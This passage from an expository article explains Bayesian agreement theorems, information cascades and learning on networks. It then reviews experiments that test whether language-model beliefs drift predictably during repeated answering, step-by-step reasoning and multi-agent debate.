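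Aaronson also points out that such an exchange is not much like an ordinary conversation. Suppose Bob gives an event a 5% chance and Alice replies that she gives it 90%. If both are Bayesians with a shared prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because he will then know her estimate and the law of iterated expectations applies. Each party uses the other's stated belief as evidence of what the other has observed, as *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* explains, so Bob isn't haggling over a number between 5% and 90%.

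### Two coins

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and consider whether the coins match. Whichever side an agent sees, it gives a match a probability of 0.5, because the other coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. Both announce 0.5, and neither learns anything from the other's announcement, however many times they repeat it. If either agent said which side its coin showed, the other would know whether the coins match.

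The agents' beliefs are equal and common knowledge, and they are martingales that never change. The agents agree perfectly without having used any of their information. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) use this example in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* to show that agreement does not imply accuracy without further assumptions.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that exact cases of this kind are rare. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, an agent that sees heads assigns a probability of 0.51 to a match, and an agent that sees tails assigns 0.49. Each announcement therefore reveals which side the agent saw, and after one exchange both agents know whether the coins match.

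But this depends on exact reports. If the agents round to the nearest tenth, both say 0.5 again. If they draw a "match" or "no match" answer at random from their beliefs, as in the Dirichlet model, hearing "match" raises the listener's probability that the other coin shows heads only from 0.51 to 0.52. So even if the problem is rare in theory, it remains a concern when agents exchange only answers, whereas agents that exchange their reasoning could tell each other what their coins show.

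Frongillo and colleagues found that agreement does imply accuracy when the agents' signals are substitutes, meaning that learning one signal is worth less to someone who already knows the other. This must remain true after the agents have narrowed down what each other's signals could be. They call an estimate accurate if it is close to the one the agents would reach by pooling all their information.

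The coins violate the condition. Seeing the first coin doesn't reduce the expected squared error, but then seeing the second reduces it from 0.25 to 0. Two independent signals that are each 70% accurate satisfy the condition. The first reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.21, and the second reduces it by less, to 0.181.

Agreement here has to hold on average over all the signals the agents might have received. If two agents each have a 70% accurate signal for the same answer, both have a belief of 0.7 before they speak, but only because their signals happened to match. Exchanging equal beliefs can still be worthwhile, as it is here, where it moves both agents to 0.845.

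How far agents should update on each other's beliefs depends on how much their evidence overlaps. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that is biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, with equal probability. Someone tosses it twice, and each of two agents sees one of the tosses, chosen at random. Neither knows which toss the other saw. If both see heads, each initially believes with probability 0.9 that the coin favours heads. After sharing their beliefs, they would stay at 0.9 if they knew they had seen the same toss, and move to about 0.99 if they knew they had seen different tosses. Since they can't tell, they move to 0.94. Agents built from the same language model face a similar problem, because a peer's agreement may come from the same training data and contain little new evidence.

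### Information cascades

Agents can also lose information by speaking in turn. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which it is best for each individual to ignore private information and follow those ahead. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar theory of herd behaviour the same year.

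Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be correct, and each agent receives an independent signal that is 70% accurate. The agents answer one at a time. Each sees all the earlier answers but not the signals behind them, and gives the answer it considers more likely. An agent that finds both answers equally likely follows its own signal. In the table, A is correct, but the first two signals favour B.

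| Agent | Private signal | Belief in A from earlier answers | Belief in A with own signal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.50 | 0.30 | B |
| 2 | B | 0.30 | 0.155 | B |
| 3 | A | 0.155 | 0.30 | B |
| 4 | A | 0.155 | 0.30 | B |
| 5 | A | 0.155 | 0.30 | B |
| 6 | A | 0.155 | 0.30 | B |

The third agent would answer B with either signal, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its answer. The fourth is then in the same position and also answers B, as does every agent after it. Four of the six signals favour A, and an agent that saw them all would have a belief of 0.845 in A, but all six agents answer B.

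A cascade starts as soon as one answer leads by two. With 70% accurate signals, it settles on the correct answer with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, and on the wrong one 15.5% of the time. A simultaneous majority vote among 101 agents with equally accurate signals would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Later agents in the sequence are right more often than the 70% they would achieve alone, but the group uses almost none of its evidence.

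The agents know that their unanimous answer rests on the equivalent of two signals, and they correctly give it a probability of 84.5%. An outsider who treated a hundred matching answers as a hundred independent judgements would be far too confident in the answer.

The cascade is also fragile because it rests on so little evidence. If everyone learned of one more 70% accurate signal for A, their belief from public information would rise from 0.155 to 0.30. The next agent with a private signal for A would then be undecided and answer A. The Ohio State University lecture notes *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* give sudden shifts towards eating oat bran or drinking red wine as examples of such reversals.

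The cascade would not occur if the agents announced their beliefs. In the table's example, the third agent would announce 0.30, but it would have announced 0.07 if its signal had favoured B, so everyone could infer its signal. Cascades are therefore a particular risk in debates where agents take turns and report only their answers.

### Where sequential learning stops

Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, used the martingale property to determine where such sequences can end. For someone who sees only the agents' answers, the odds against the truth are a non-negative martingale under the true distribution, so they settle at a finite value with probability 1. Belief in the truth therefore can't settle at 0. In the example, it stops at 0.155, and the agents never become certain of the wrong answer.

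Whether belief in the truth reaches 1 depends on the private signals. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, summarise the condition for wrong herds as bounded private beliefs, meaning no private signal can bring an agent arbitrarily close to certainty. A 70% accurate signal changes the odds by a factor of only 7/3, so once the public record has moved them by more than that, no agent's signal can outweigh it.

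If private signals can be arbitrarily strong, an agent will occasionally receive one that overturns the public belief, however strongly that belief favors one answer. The agent breaks from the herd, and later agents infer that it had a strong signal. Answers therefore keep carrying information until the public belief reaches certainty, so the belief can't settle at an intermediate value. It also can't converge to certainty in a falsehood, so it must converge to the truth.

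This argument assumes that all the agents want the same thing. Smith and Sørensen found another way learning can stall when preferences differ. Suppose some agents want to give the correct answer and others gain by giving the wrong one. The public belief can then settle at a point where the probability of each answer is the same under both hypotheses. Agents keep giving both answers forever, but nobody learns anything more from them.

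### How often evidence misleads a Bayesian

The odds martingale also limits the chance of ever becoming confident in a falsehood. Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, applies to any non-negative martingale M that starts at M₀:

P(M ever reaches c) ≤ M₀ / c

To see why, suppose M is the fortune of a gambler who starts with M₀ in a fair game and stops on reaching c. Because the game is fair, the gambler's expected final fortune is at most M₀. The final fortune is at least c in every run that reaches c and never negative in the others, so c times the probability of reaching c can't exceed M₀.

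Now let M be the odds against the truth. If belief in the truth starts at p, the odds start at (1 − p)/p, and for the belief to fall to q they must reach (1 − q)/q. The chance that this ever happens is at most

[(1 − p)/p] × [q/(1 − q)]

The earlier bound on the odds covered one chosen moment, but this one covers every moment at once.

| Belief in the truth ever falls to | Maximum probability, starting at 0.5 | Maximum probability, starting at 0.2 |
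|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

If an agent is 99% confident in a false answer, its belief in the true one is at most 0.01. If that belief starts at 0.5, it falls this low on at most about one question in 99, however much evidence the agent reads and whenever it stops.

If an agent receives endless independent signals, each 70% accurate, the probability that its belief in the truth ever falls to 0.155 or lower is (3/7)², or 18.4%, which is exactly the inequality's upper bound. This agent eventually recovers. In the cascade, the probability of reaching 0.155 is lower, at 15.5%, but agents that reach it never recover.

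Both the inequality and the martingale it comes from require correct likelihoods. Suppose five copies of a model all repeat one answer that is 70% accurate, and a listener treats them as five independent witnesses. In the 30% of cases where the answer is wrong, the listener's belief in it still rises from 0.5 to 0.986. If the listener's model were correct, the probability of ever becoming that confident in a false answer would be at most 1.4%.

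### What secures the truth

Joseph Doob's consistency theorem gives conditions under which a Bayesian agent does learn the truth. As evidence accumulates, the agent's belief in an answer converges to the probability it would assign after seeing the full infinite sequence of evidence. If that sequence determines which answer is correct, this probability is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other.

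For repeated observations, the theorem has three conditions: the hypotheses must be identifiable, meaning that they give the observations different distributions; the prior must include the truth; and informative evidence must keep arriving. For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 70% of the time. These two hypotheses are identifiable because they imply different long-run shares of heads. An agent that gives each some probability and sees endless independent tosses will become certain which is true.

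Doob's guarantee holds with probability 1 under the agent's own prior. So if the agent considers a finite list of answers and gives each a positive probability, the guarantee holds for every answer on the list. With infinitely many hypotheses, the guarantee can fail on a set of hypotheses whose total prior probability is 0, and the truth could be in that set.

Asking a language model the same question forever would not satisfy these conditions on its own because, as in the Dirichlet model, an agent would learn only how often each answer comes up. To learn which answer is correct, the agent needs evidence whose distribution depends on the truth, such as a calculation it can check or a record of the model's accuracy on similar questions.

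Extra rounds of discussion also do not meet the requirement for unlimited evidence. If five agents each hold one independent, 70% accurate signal, perfect pooling makes them right 83.7% of the time, and further talk among Bayesians cannot improve on that. Another round can help language models because, unlike ideal Bayesians, they have not already worked out everything that follows from their evidence. A model may find an arithmetic mistake simply by trying again.

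### Averaging on networks

Exact Bayesian inference is difficult when agents see only some of their peers, because each must work out who has influenced whom. In a simpler rule, which Morris DeGroot studied in 1974, each agent replaces its belief with a weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs and usually its own. The agents keep the same weights in every round and do not correct for hearing the same information twice.

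Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when this rule leads a large society to the truth. If every agent can influence every other, directly or indirectly, and the network has no fixed cycle that keeps beliefs oscillating, all beliefs converge to the same average of the initial beliefs, weighted by each agent's influence. An agent has more influence if influential agents listen to it.

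Golub and Jackson assume that each agent starts with an independent estimate of some quantity, and that these estimates are correct on average. They prove that the shared estimate converges to the truth as the society grows if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero. Otherwise that agent's initial error never averages out.

When all links run both ways and agents weight their neighbours equally, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of neighbours. Suppose one central agent listens to all n agents, including itself, while each of the others listens only to itself and the centre. The centre's influence is then n/(3n − 2), which approaches a third as the society grows. Golub and Jackson show that a small group can also prevent a society from learning the truth, if the group's size stays limited as the society grows and it keeps receiving at least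 some fixed share of everyone else's attention, even indirectly.

In this model, fast agreement does not indicate accuracy. Agents agree after one round whether they all adopt one agent's belief or all give equal weight to everyone's. Adopting one agent's belief also means adopting that agent's error, while equal weighting makes the shared estimate as accurate as any weighted average of their beliefs can be.

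The assumption that estimates are correct on average fits quantities such as temperature better than it fits beliefs about which answer is right. If each agent receives a signal that is 70% accurate, about 70% of agents start with a belief of 0.7 in the correct answer and the rest start with 0.3. Balanced averaging brings a large group to about 0.58, although a Bayesian who saw all the signals would be almost certain of the correct answer. The agents are nearly always right if they then choose the answer they consider more likely, but each is right only 58% of the time if they pick answers at random in proportion to their beliefs.

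### Bayesian learning on networks

Mossel and colleagues studied Bayesian agents on a network who repeatedly announce which of two answers they consider more likely. Each agent starts with one private signal, and the signals are independent given the correct answer. The agents know the network and remember everything they have seen. If the network is connected and every link runs both ways, the probability that every agent eventually settles on the correct answer approaches 1 as the number of agents grows.

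The result also requires that the beliefs produced by private signals have a continuous distribution, so that no exact value has a positive probability. This rules out persistent ties, which can otherwise block the flow of information. The signals can be weak and bounded, because agents answer repeatedly and information flows in both directions. In sequential herding, such signals allow a wrong herd to last.

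Their argument uses agreement as evidence of accuracy. On a very large network, two distant agents will have nearly settled on their choices before any information can pass between them, so their choices are almost independent given the correct answer. But all the agents eventually agree, so these two choices almost always match. Nearly independent choices can match this often only if each is nearly certain given the correct answer, and because the signals are informative, each agent almost always chooses correctly. The argument doesn't apply to a typical debate among five agents that all see each other, because no two of them are far apart.

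One-way attention can also prevent learning. Mossel and colleagues describe a "royal family" of five agents who watch each other and are watched by everyone else. The other agents, the commoners, watch only the royals and their own immediate neighbours, and one royal watches one commoner. If each signal is 60% accurate, all five royals are initially wrong with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Their five matching answers then outweigh a commoner's own signal and those of two neighbours, so the commoners follow them. The chance of this error stays at about 1% even if there are a million commoners whose pooled signals would settle the question.

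These agents give their best answer in each round. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2012) considers agents that also care about being right later, and so might give a worse answer now to learn more from others. Such agents still learn the truth on large connected networks if each agent watches no more than some fixed number of others and can influence each of them through a short chain.

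Without the limit on how many others an agent watches, learning can fail even if all links run both ways. In one example, a king watches a large population whose members see only him. He has better-informed advisers, and he threatens to stop passing on what he learns if anyone gives a particular answer. The people therefore all give the other answer at first, which hides their private signals from him. Later they copy him, so if the advisers are wrong, everyone else is too. If the people had cared only about the current round, they would have answered honestly, and with a large population the king would almost certainly have learned the truth from them.

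## What measurements on language models show

A language model's belief is a martingale only if nothing in the record predicts its next change. Researchers have looked for predictable changes in single models that answer or reason at length and in groups of models that debate. Some measured probabilities and others measured answers or votes, and a result for one measure may not hold for the others.

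### What counts as a test

An unchanged average belief is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. Suppose agents start with a belief of 0.7 in the correct answer on half of a test set, and debate raises it to 0.8. On the other half they start at 0.3, and debate lowers it to 0.2. The average belief is 0.5 before and after, but the property fails because an agent's starting belief predicts which way it will move. A group that follows its majority would produce this pattern.

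A stricter test regresses the change in belief on the belief before it. In the example, the changes differ by 0.2 and the starting beliefs by 0.4, so the slope is 0.5. For a martingale, the slope, the intercept and the coefficient of any other variable in the record, such as the previous change or the number of peers who agree, are all zero.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) proposed a test that compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in belief, with the fall in uncertainty, where a belief p has uncertainty p(1 − p). For a martingale the two are equal on average. For example, if a belief of 0.6 moves to 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability, the movement is 0.04, and the uncertainty falls by an average of 0.04, from 0.24 to 0.20.

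A belief that keeps swinging between 0.4 and 0.8 accumulates movement without becoming more certain, which suggests overreaction. A belief that regularly rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 suggests underreaction. Its movement is only 0.04, but its uncertainty falls by 0.16, so an observer could have predicted the later steps from the earlier ones.

These tests depend on accurate measurements of belief. Suppose an agent's belief stays at 0.6 and a researcher estimates it in each round from five answers. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.22, and a high estimate usually precedes a lower one. The regression would have a negative slope and the movement would look excessive, even though the belief is constant. Reading the probabilities of the answer options directly from the model avoids this problem.

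Researchers can let a model generate its own evidence, which tests whether its predictions are coherent, or give it other agents' answers, which tests whether its beliefs drift under the true distribution of those answers. A model could pass either test and fail the other, because the two tests draw evidence from different probability distributions.

### One model that answers repeatedly

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran an early test on language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The researchers used artificial tasks, such as continuing a sequence of random numbers, for which the correct Bayesian answer is known. The models violated the martingale property, and the paper concluded that they are not Bayesian in general.

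In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) objected that people rarely use language models for such tasks, and turned to multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same question many times in one response, one letter per line. Before each letter, they recorded the exact probability the model gave every option. This is the predictive resampling that Fong and colleagues described, with a language model supplying the predictions. The language model also resembles the isolated agent in the debate model, which sees only its own previous answers.

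On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The early shift violates the martingale property. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the later stability does not show that the property holds, because changes after different histories could cancel out in the average.

They therefore also started from particular histories of up to eight answers and compared the model's immediate prediction with its average prediction several answers later. The gap between the two shrank when the prompt included five "seed" answers that the model had given independently to the plain question. It shrank further when they fine-tuned the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

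The instructions may account for some of the stability. Llama's prompt instructs the model to draw every letter independently and to ignore its earlier answers. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would give the same probabilities on every line, so its belief would be a martingale, but only because it ignored the record.

A belief can also settle at a poor value. Llama answered 78% of the commonsense questions correctly when asked directly. When Kim and colleagues instead took its most frequent answer from long sequences without seeds, accuracy fell to 50%. With five seeds, accuracy returned to 78%.

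Coherence did not guarantee calibration either. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. On the commonsense questions, adding seeds reduced the drift but increased Llama's average calibration error from 0.127 without seeds to 0.152 with one and 0.197 with five. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the same change reduced the error from 0.176 to 0.128. OLMo's calibration error on the general-knowledge questions was 0.094 in the version with the most drift but 0.299 in the version with both fine-tuning and seeds.

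We would expect this from the theory, because the martingale property relates an agent's belief to its later beliefs, whereas calibration relates the belief to the facts.

### Reasoning that favours its starting point

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) applied the regression test to models that reason in steps. They regressed the change in belief at a step on the belief before that step, and used the slope as the score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which they call belief entrenchment. If the score is 0.1, the expected change per step is 0.05 higher from a belief of 0.8 than from a belief of 0.3.

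The tests covered GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, using three kinds of question. The first kind, taken from Metaculus and Polymarket, asked the models to forecast events. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The third asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

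Each model worked through the questions with no system prompt, with one that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that told it to argue only for its existing belief. It either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself that took the opposite side. Each combination of question type and way of reasoning has 18 scores. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Questions | Average score, reasoning alone | Positive and significant | Average score, debating a clone | Positive and significant |
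|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

When models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The three exceptions came from paper acceptance under the prompt to defend the existing belief. Without that prompt, all 36 scores were positive, so the prompt cannot be the only cause of entrenchment.

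Debate appears to remove entrenchment from forecasting, but the debate scores are much noisier. For example, a score of −0.093 in a forecasting debate was not significant, while a score of 0.012 for a model reasoning alone was. A pooled regression led He and colleagues to conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but for paper acceptance the average score was higher in debate. A step of debate may also contain more argument than a step of solitary reasoning, so the averages for the two are not strictly comparable.

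The beliefs in this study are estimates by GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rather than probabilities read from the models. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated after each step how likely the proposition was. Its estimates correlated with those of two human evaluators at 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each. But GPT-4o was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so a positive score could mean that one-sided reasoning swayed GPT-4o's estimates, whether or not the reasoning model became more confident.

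A positive score also does not necessarily mean that reasoning did harm. Suppose a model's first beliefs are always 0.6 or 0.4, but the side it favours is right 80% of the time. Reasoning that moved these beliefs to 0.8 and 0.2 would improve their calibration, but it would still violate the martingale property, with a score of 2, because the first beliefs were underconfident.

He and colleagues found some evidence against this benign explanation. In forecasting, combinations of model, prompt and method with scores further from zero also had less accurate probabilities. They did not find this relationship in paper acceptance, and they attribute its absence to noise in conference decisions.

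The score also misses some violations. If every belief rose by 0.05 at each step, the slope would be zero and the drift would appear only in the intercept. The score therefore detects one kind of predictability, the tendency of beliefs to become more or less extreme.

### Average accuracy over five rounds

Choi and colleagues tested the theorem on groups of five identical agents, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They estimated belief in the correct answer as the agents' mean accuracy before any vote. The table gives the results for Qwen when every agent saw every other agent's answers. "Alone" is the accuracy of a single agent that never debated, averaged over five runs.

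| Benchmark | Questions | Alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 81.4% | 54.0% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Professional Medicine | 272 | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| Formal Logic | 126 | 49.1% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 42.5% | 40.5% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 300 | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
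| CommonsenseQA | 300 | 81.5% | 82.3% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better response) | 300 | 47.7% | 46.1% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 45.6% |

From round 1 onwards, accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less on Professional Medicine, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF, which fits Choi and colleagues' description of the series as essentially flat. But on Formal Logic, accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%.

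This fall of 8.9 percentage points is twice the largest standard error that random copying would produce. If the agents had only copied each other at random after round 1, the change in the share of correct agents on any one question would have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average over 126 questions would have a standard error of at most 4.5 points. One result of this size among seven benchmarks is not conclusive, but the calculation assumes the most variable case, in which every group starts evenly split and ends in consensus. A more realistic mixture of questions would give a smaller standard error, making the fall harder to attribute to chance.

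The largest changes happened before the flat stretch. The series that Choi and colleagues published starts at round 1, after the agents had read each other's initial answers. The initial answers must have been about as accurate as a single agent's, because a majority vote on them was right 99% of the time on arithmetic. In the first exchange, mean accuracy therefore fell from about 81% to 54% on arithmetic and from about 87% to 77% on GSM8K. The theorem also covers this exchange and predicts no expected change.

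Llama's accuracy fell similarly on GSM8K, from 73.9% alone to 65.5% in round 1, and on arithmetic, from 73.2% to 63.4%, before recovering to 69.8% on arithmetic in round 2. It rose in round 1 on CommonsenseQA, from 67.7% to 71.7%, and on HH-RLHF, from 44.4% to 50.6%.

Cut-off responses, rather than persuasion, may explain the falls in accuracy. Choi and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Batra, Thukral and colleagues adapted the same procedure to newer models in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) and found that this limit cut off 28–50% of responses from Qwen3.5-9B before the final answer. If the older Qwen was also cut off when it responded to several long solutions, agents that knew the right answer would have been counted as wrong, and measured accuracy would have fallen without a change in belief.

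How researchers extract answers can change whether debate appears to help or hurt accuracy. Choi and colleagues scored the GSM8K experiments with two extraction methods. With their own method, the vote was right 94.0% of the time before debate and 88.7% after two rounds. With the older method used by Du and colleagues, it was right 67.0% of the time before debate and 75.3% after two rounds.

### Rerunning the next round

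Average accuracy over a whole debate can hide changes that cancel out, so Choi and colleagues also examined single rounds. They ran the next round of a debate on Formal Logic five times from the same point and compared the mean accuracy of those runs with the accuracy before the round.

| Model and round | Accuracy before | Mean of five runs of the next round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, round 1 | 36.3% | 38.6% | +2.3 |
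| Qwen, round 2 | 40.0% | 41.0% | +1.0 |
| Qwen, round 3 | 37.1% | 37.9% | +0.8 |
| Llama, round 1 | 45.1% | 44.6% | −0.5 |
| Llama, round 2 | 44.3% | 45.2% | +0.9 |
| Llama, round 3 | 47.9% | 49.0% | +1.1 |

The differences are small, which is evidence against large drift in these rounds. Five of the six are positive, but that would happen about one time in ten if rises and falls were equally likely.

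The "before" figures limit the precision of the comparison. Each comes from one set of answers, five for each of 126 questions, so its standard error could be as large as 2 percentage points even if the answers were independent given the agents' beliefs. More runs of the next round would not reduce this error. The check could probably detect a drift of 5 points in one round but not a drift of 1 point, which would add up if repeated over a long debate. The decline on Formal Logic in the fully connected debate averaged 2.2 points per round, close to the smallest drift the check could detect.

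Unlike that debate, the reruns also arranged the agents in a ring, where each agent sees only its neighbours. Identical agents on a ring should have constant average accuracy even when individual beliefs drift, so a flat average over 126 questions cannot rule out drift from particular points in individual debates.

The reruns may also have conditioned on more information than the theorem does, since the theorem averages over the answers that agents are about to give. If Choi and colleagues kept those answers fixed and repeated only the responses to them, as their description suggests, then in the Dirichlet model each agent's next belief was already determined. The five runs would measure that one belief more precisely instead of averaging over the beliefs that other answers could have produced. A fuller test would rerun both the answers and the responses many times and report results for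 each question separately.

### The vote before and after debate

The case for voting instead of debating rests on how often the agents' vote is right, which the martingale theorem does not cover. Across the seven benchmarks, a vote among five Qwen agents was right an average of 76.9% of the time before debate, 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. For Llama, the figures were 72.4%, 69.3% and 67.6%. Single agents averaged 72.1% for Qwen and 62.0% for Llama.

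For Qwen, two-round debate did worse than the initial vote overall only because of arithmetic and GSM8K, where measured accuracy fell sharply in the first exchange. On arithmetic, the accuracy of the voted answer fell from 99% to 76%. On the other five benchmarks, two-round debate was better than the initial vote by an average of 1.3 percentage points for Qwen and worse by 1.4 points for Llama. Without the mathematics results, these experiments show no consistent accuracy advantage for either procedure, though voting takes less computation.

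Choi and colleagues also ran smaller tests with other models. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a vote before debate was right 94.3% of the time on GSM8K, and a two-round debate was right 94.0% of the time. Three GPT-4 agents scored 99.7% on arithmetic before debate and 98.7% after two rounds. On CommonsenseQA, their score went from 87.2% to 87.8%. Debate can't improve accuracy much when models are already this accurate, so these results are little evidence of how it would affect harder questions.

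Batra and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using debates among three copies of the same model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. They allowed 2,048 tokens per response and compared votes only on multiple-choice questions for which they could extract every initial and final answer. Three rounds of debate raised the accuracy of the vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma. The rise of 0.5 points for Llama could easily be chance. Answers they could not extract were most common before the debate, so including them would have increased the apparent gain to about three points.

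A vote can improve even when no agent's expected accuracy does, as in the earlier example of random copying on easy and hard questions. A gain of one point is therefore not evidence of upward drift in individual beliefs. To test for that drift, researchers would need to report mean individual accuracy alongside the vote, preferably separately for easy and hard questions.

### How groups reach agreement

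Batra and colleagues added a control condition, called reflection, to isolate the effect of communication. Agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds, but saw only their own previous responses. The main debates had three rounds, and a longer experiment on 600 questions had twelve.

Among groups that initially disagreed, 98.9% for Qwen, 93.8% for Llama and 97.5% for Gemma were unanimous in round 12 of debate, compared with 35% to 37% under reflection. These figures are based on answers rather than measured beliefs, so we can compare them with the models of consensus from earlier sections.

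Suppose three agents start split two to one between two answers. If they count every answer they have seen, as in the Dirichlet model, and start with almost no prior weight, they are unanimous in round 12 only 45% of the time. If they move halfway towards the latest answers in every round, the figure is 74%. If each copies a random member of the group, it is 99%. The debating models behaved much more like agents that copy than agents that count, at least in how quickly they agreed.

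| Rule, starting from a 2–1 split | Unanimous in round 12 |
|---|---|
| Counting every answer, with almost no starting weight | 45% |
| Moving halfway towards the latest answers | 74% |
| Neutral copying | 99% |
| Measured in debate, groups that initially disagreed | 94–99% |

A Dirichlet group could agree more often if its agents' beliefs were already close to 0 or 1 and they initially disagreed by chance. But such agents would also have agreed under reflection, and most did not. Fast agreement is therefore evidence against the theorem's update rule, but not against the martingale property itself, because neutral copying has that property too.

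In the three-round debates that began with a 2–1 split and ended in unanimity, the initial majority's answer prevailed 76% of the time for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. These rates are above the two-thirds expected under neutral copying, but that doesn't show that the models favour the majority, because the two-thirds figure applies to debates that run until all agents agree, not to debates that stop after three rounds.

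Under neutral copying, groups that agree quickly are more likely to agree on the majority's answer. In the first round, all three agents copy the majority with probability 8/27 and the minority with probability 1/27. Among groups that become unanimous within three rounds, about 73% settle on the majority's answer. The 95% intervals for Qwen (69–83%) and Llama (67–80%) contain this figure, but Gemma's (76–89%) lies above it. Only Gemma therefore shows clear evidence of favouring the majority more than neutral copying would.

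The same data contain a hint about whether agreement tends towards the truth. For Llama, the initial majority prevailed in 64% of the unanimous outcomes that were correct and 80% of those that were wrong. This could be because correct minorities were unusually persuasive, or because majorities were wrong more often than right at the start.

We can separate these explanations roughly. Llama's overall figure of 73% implies that about 44% of the endings were correct. If every group held only the right answer and a single wrong answer, debate overturned about 29% of the correct majorities and 26% of the wrong ones. That difference could come from rounding in the published figures, so Llama's groups show no sign of a pull towards the truth.

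For Qwen, the majority prevailed in 76% of the debates that ended correctly and 76% of those that ended wrongly. Debate could still have favored correct or wrong answers despite these equal shares. If 60% of the endings were correct, for example, debate would have overturned 17% of the correct majorities and 32% of the wrong ones. The proportion of majorities overturned, reported separately for correct and wrong majorities, would test drift more directly than the share of endings in which the majority prevailed.

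### Agreement on wrong answers

After three rounds, debating groups were unanimously wrong more often than reflecting groups. The rate was 9.8% with debate and 6.6% with reflection for Qwen, and 19.2% and 11.8% for Llama. For Gemma, it was 3.6 percentage points higher with debate. When the initial majority was wrong, all three agents ended up giving that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection.

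Batra and colleagues summarise the loss of independence with an effective number of voters. If ρ is the correlation between agents' correctness on the same question, three agents are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. Uncorrelated agents count as three voters, and agents that are always right or wrong together count as one. On questions that initially divided the group, twelve rounds of debate left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. A figure of 1.02 corresponds to a correlation of 0.97.

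A final vote in such a group adds almost no information beyond one member's answer. An outsider should therefore count the three matching answers as about one judgement, though it may be better than an agent's first answer if the debate corrected some mistakes.

### What makes an agent change its answer

In the Dirichlet model, an agent counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. Batra and colleagues tested this assumption by removing parts of the peers' messages and measuring how each version changed the odds of a disagreeing peer's answer relative to the agent's own. They calculated these odds from the model's probabilities for the two answers.

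For Qwen, the peers' final answers alone multiplied these odds by about 1.8, their reasoning alone by about 3.7, and their complete messages by about 7. So the reasoning had more influence than the final answers, contrary to the model.

The reasoning accounted for 66% of the combined effect on knowledge questions and 70% on questions about values, many of which have no correct answer. Agents thus respond to arguments about as much when there is no correct answer. Whether this influence moves beliefs towards the truth depends on whether correct answers come with more persuasive reasoning than wrong ones, which this experiment did not test.

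Agents also gave extra weight to their own answers. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses so that a peer's text appeared to be the agent's own previous opinion. This raised the odds that the agent would give the answer in that text by a factor of 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. The Dirichlet model, by contrast, assumes that an agent gives its own latest answer the same weight as any other.

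This self-anchoring need not make the group's average drift, because if every agent gives itself the same extra weight, a correct agent resists change as much as a wrong one. But it would slow agreement, so the speed of agreement in the twelve-round debates is more notable.

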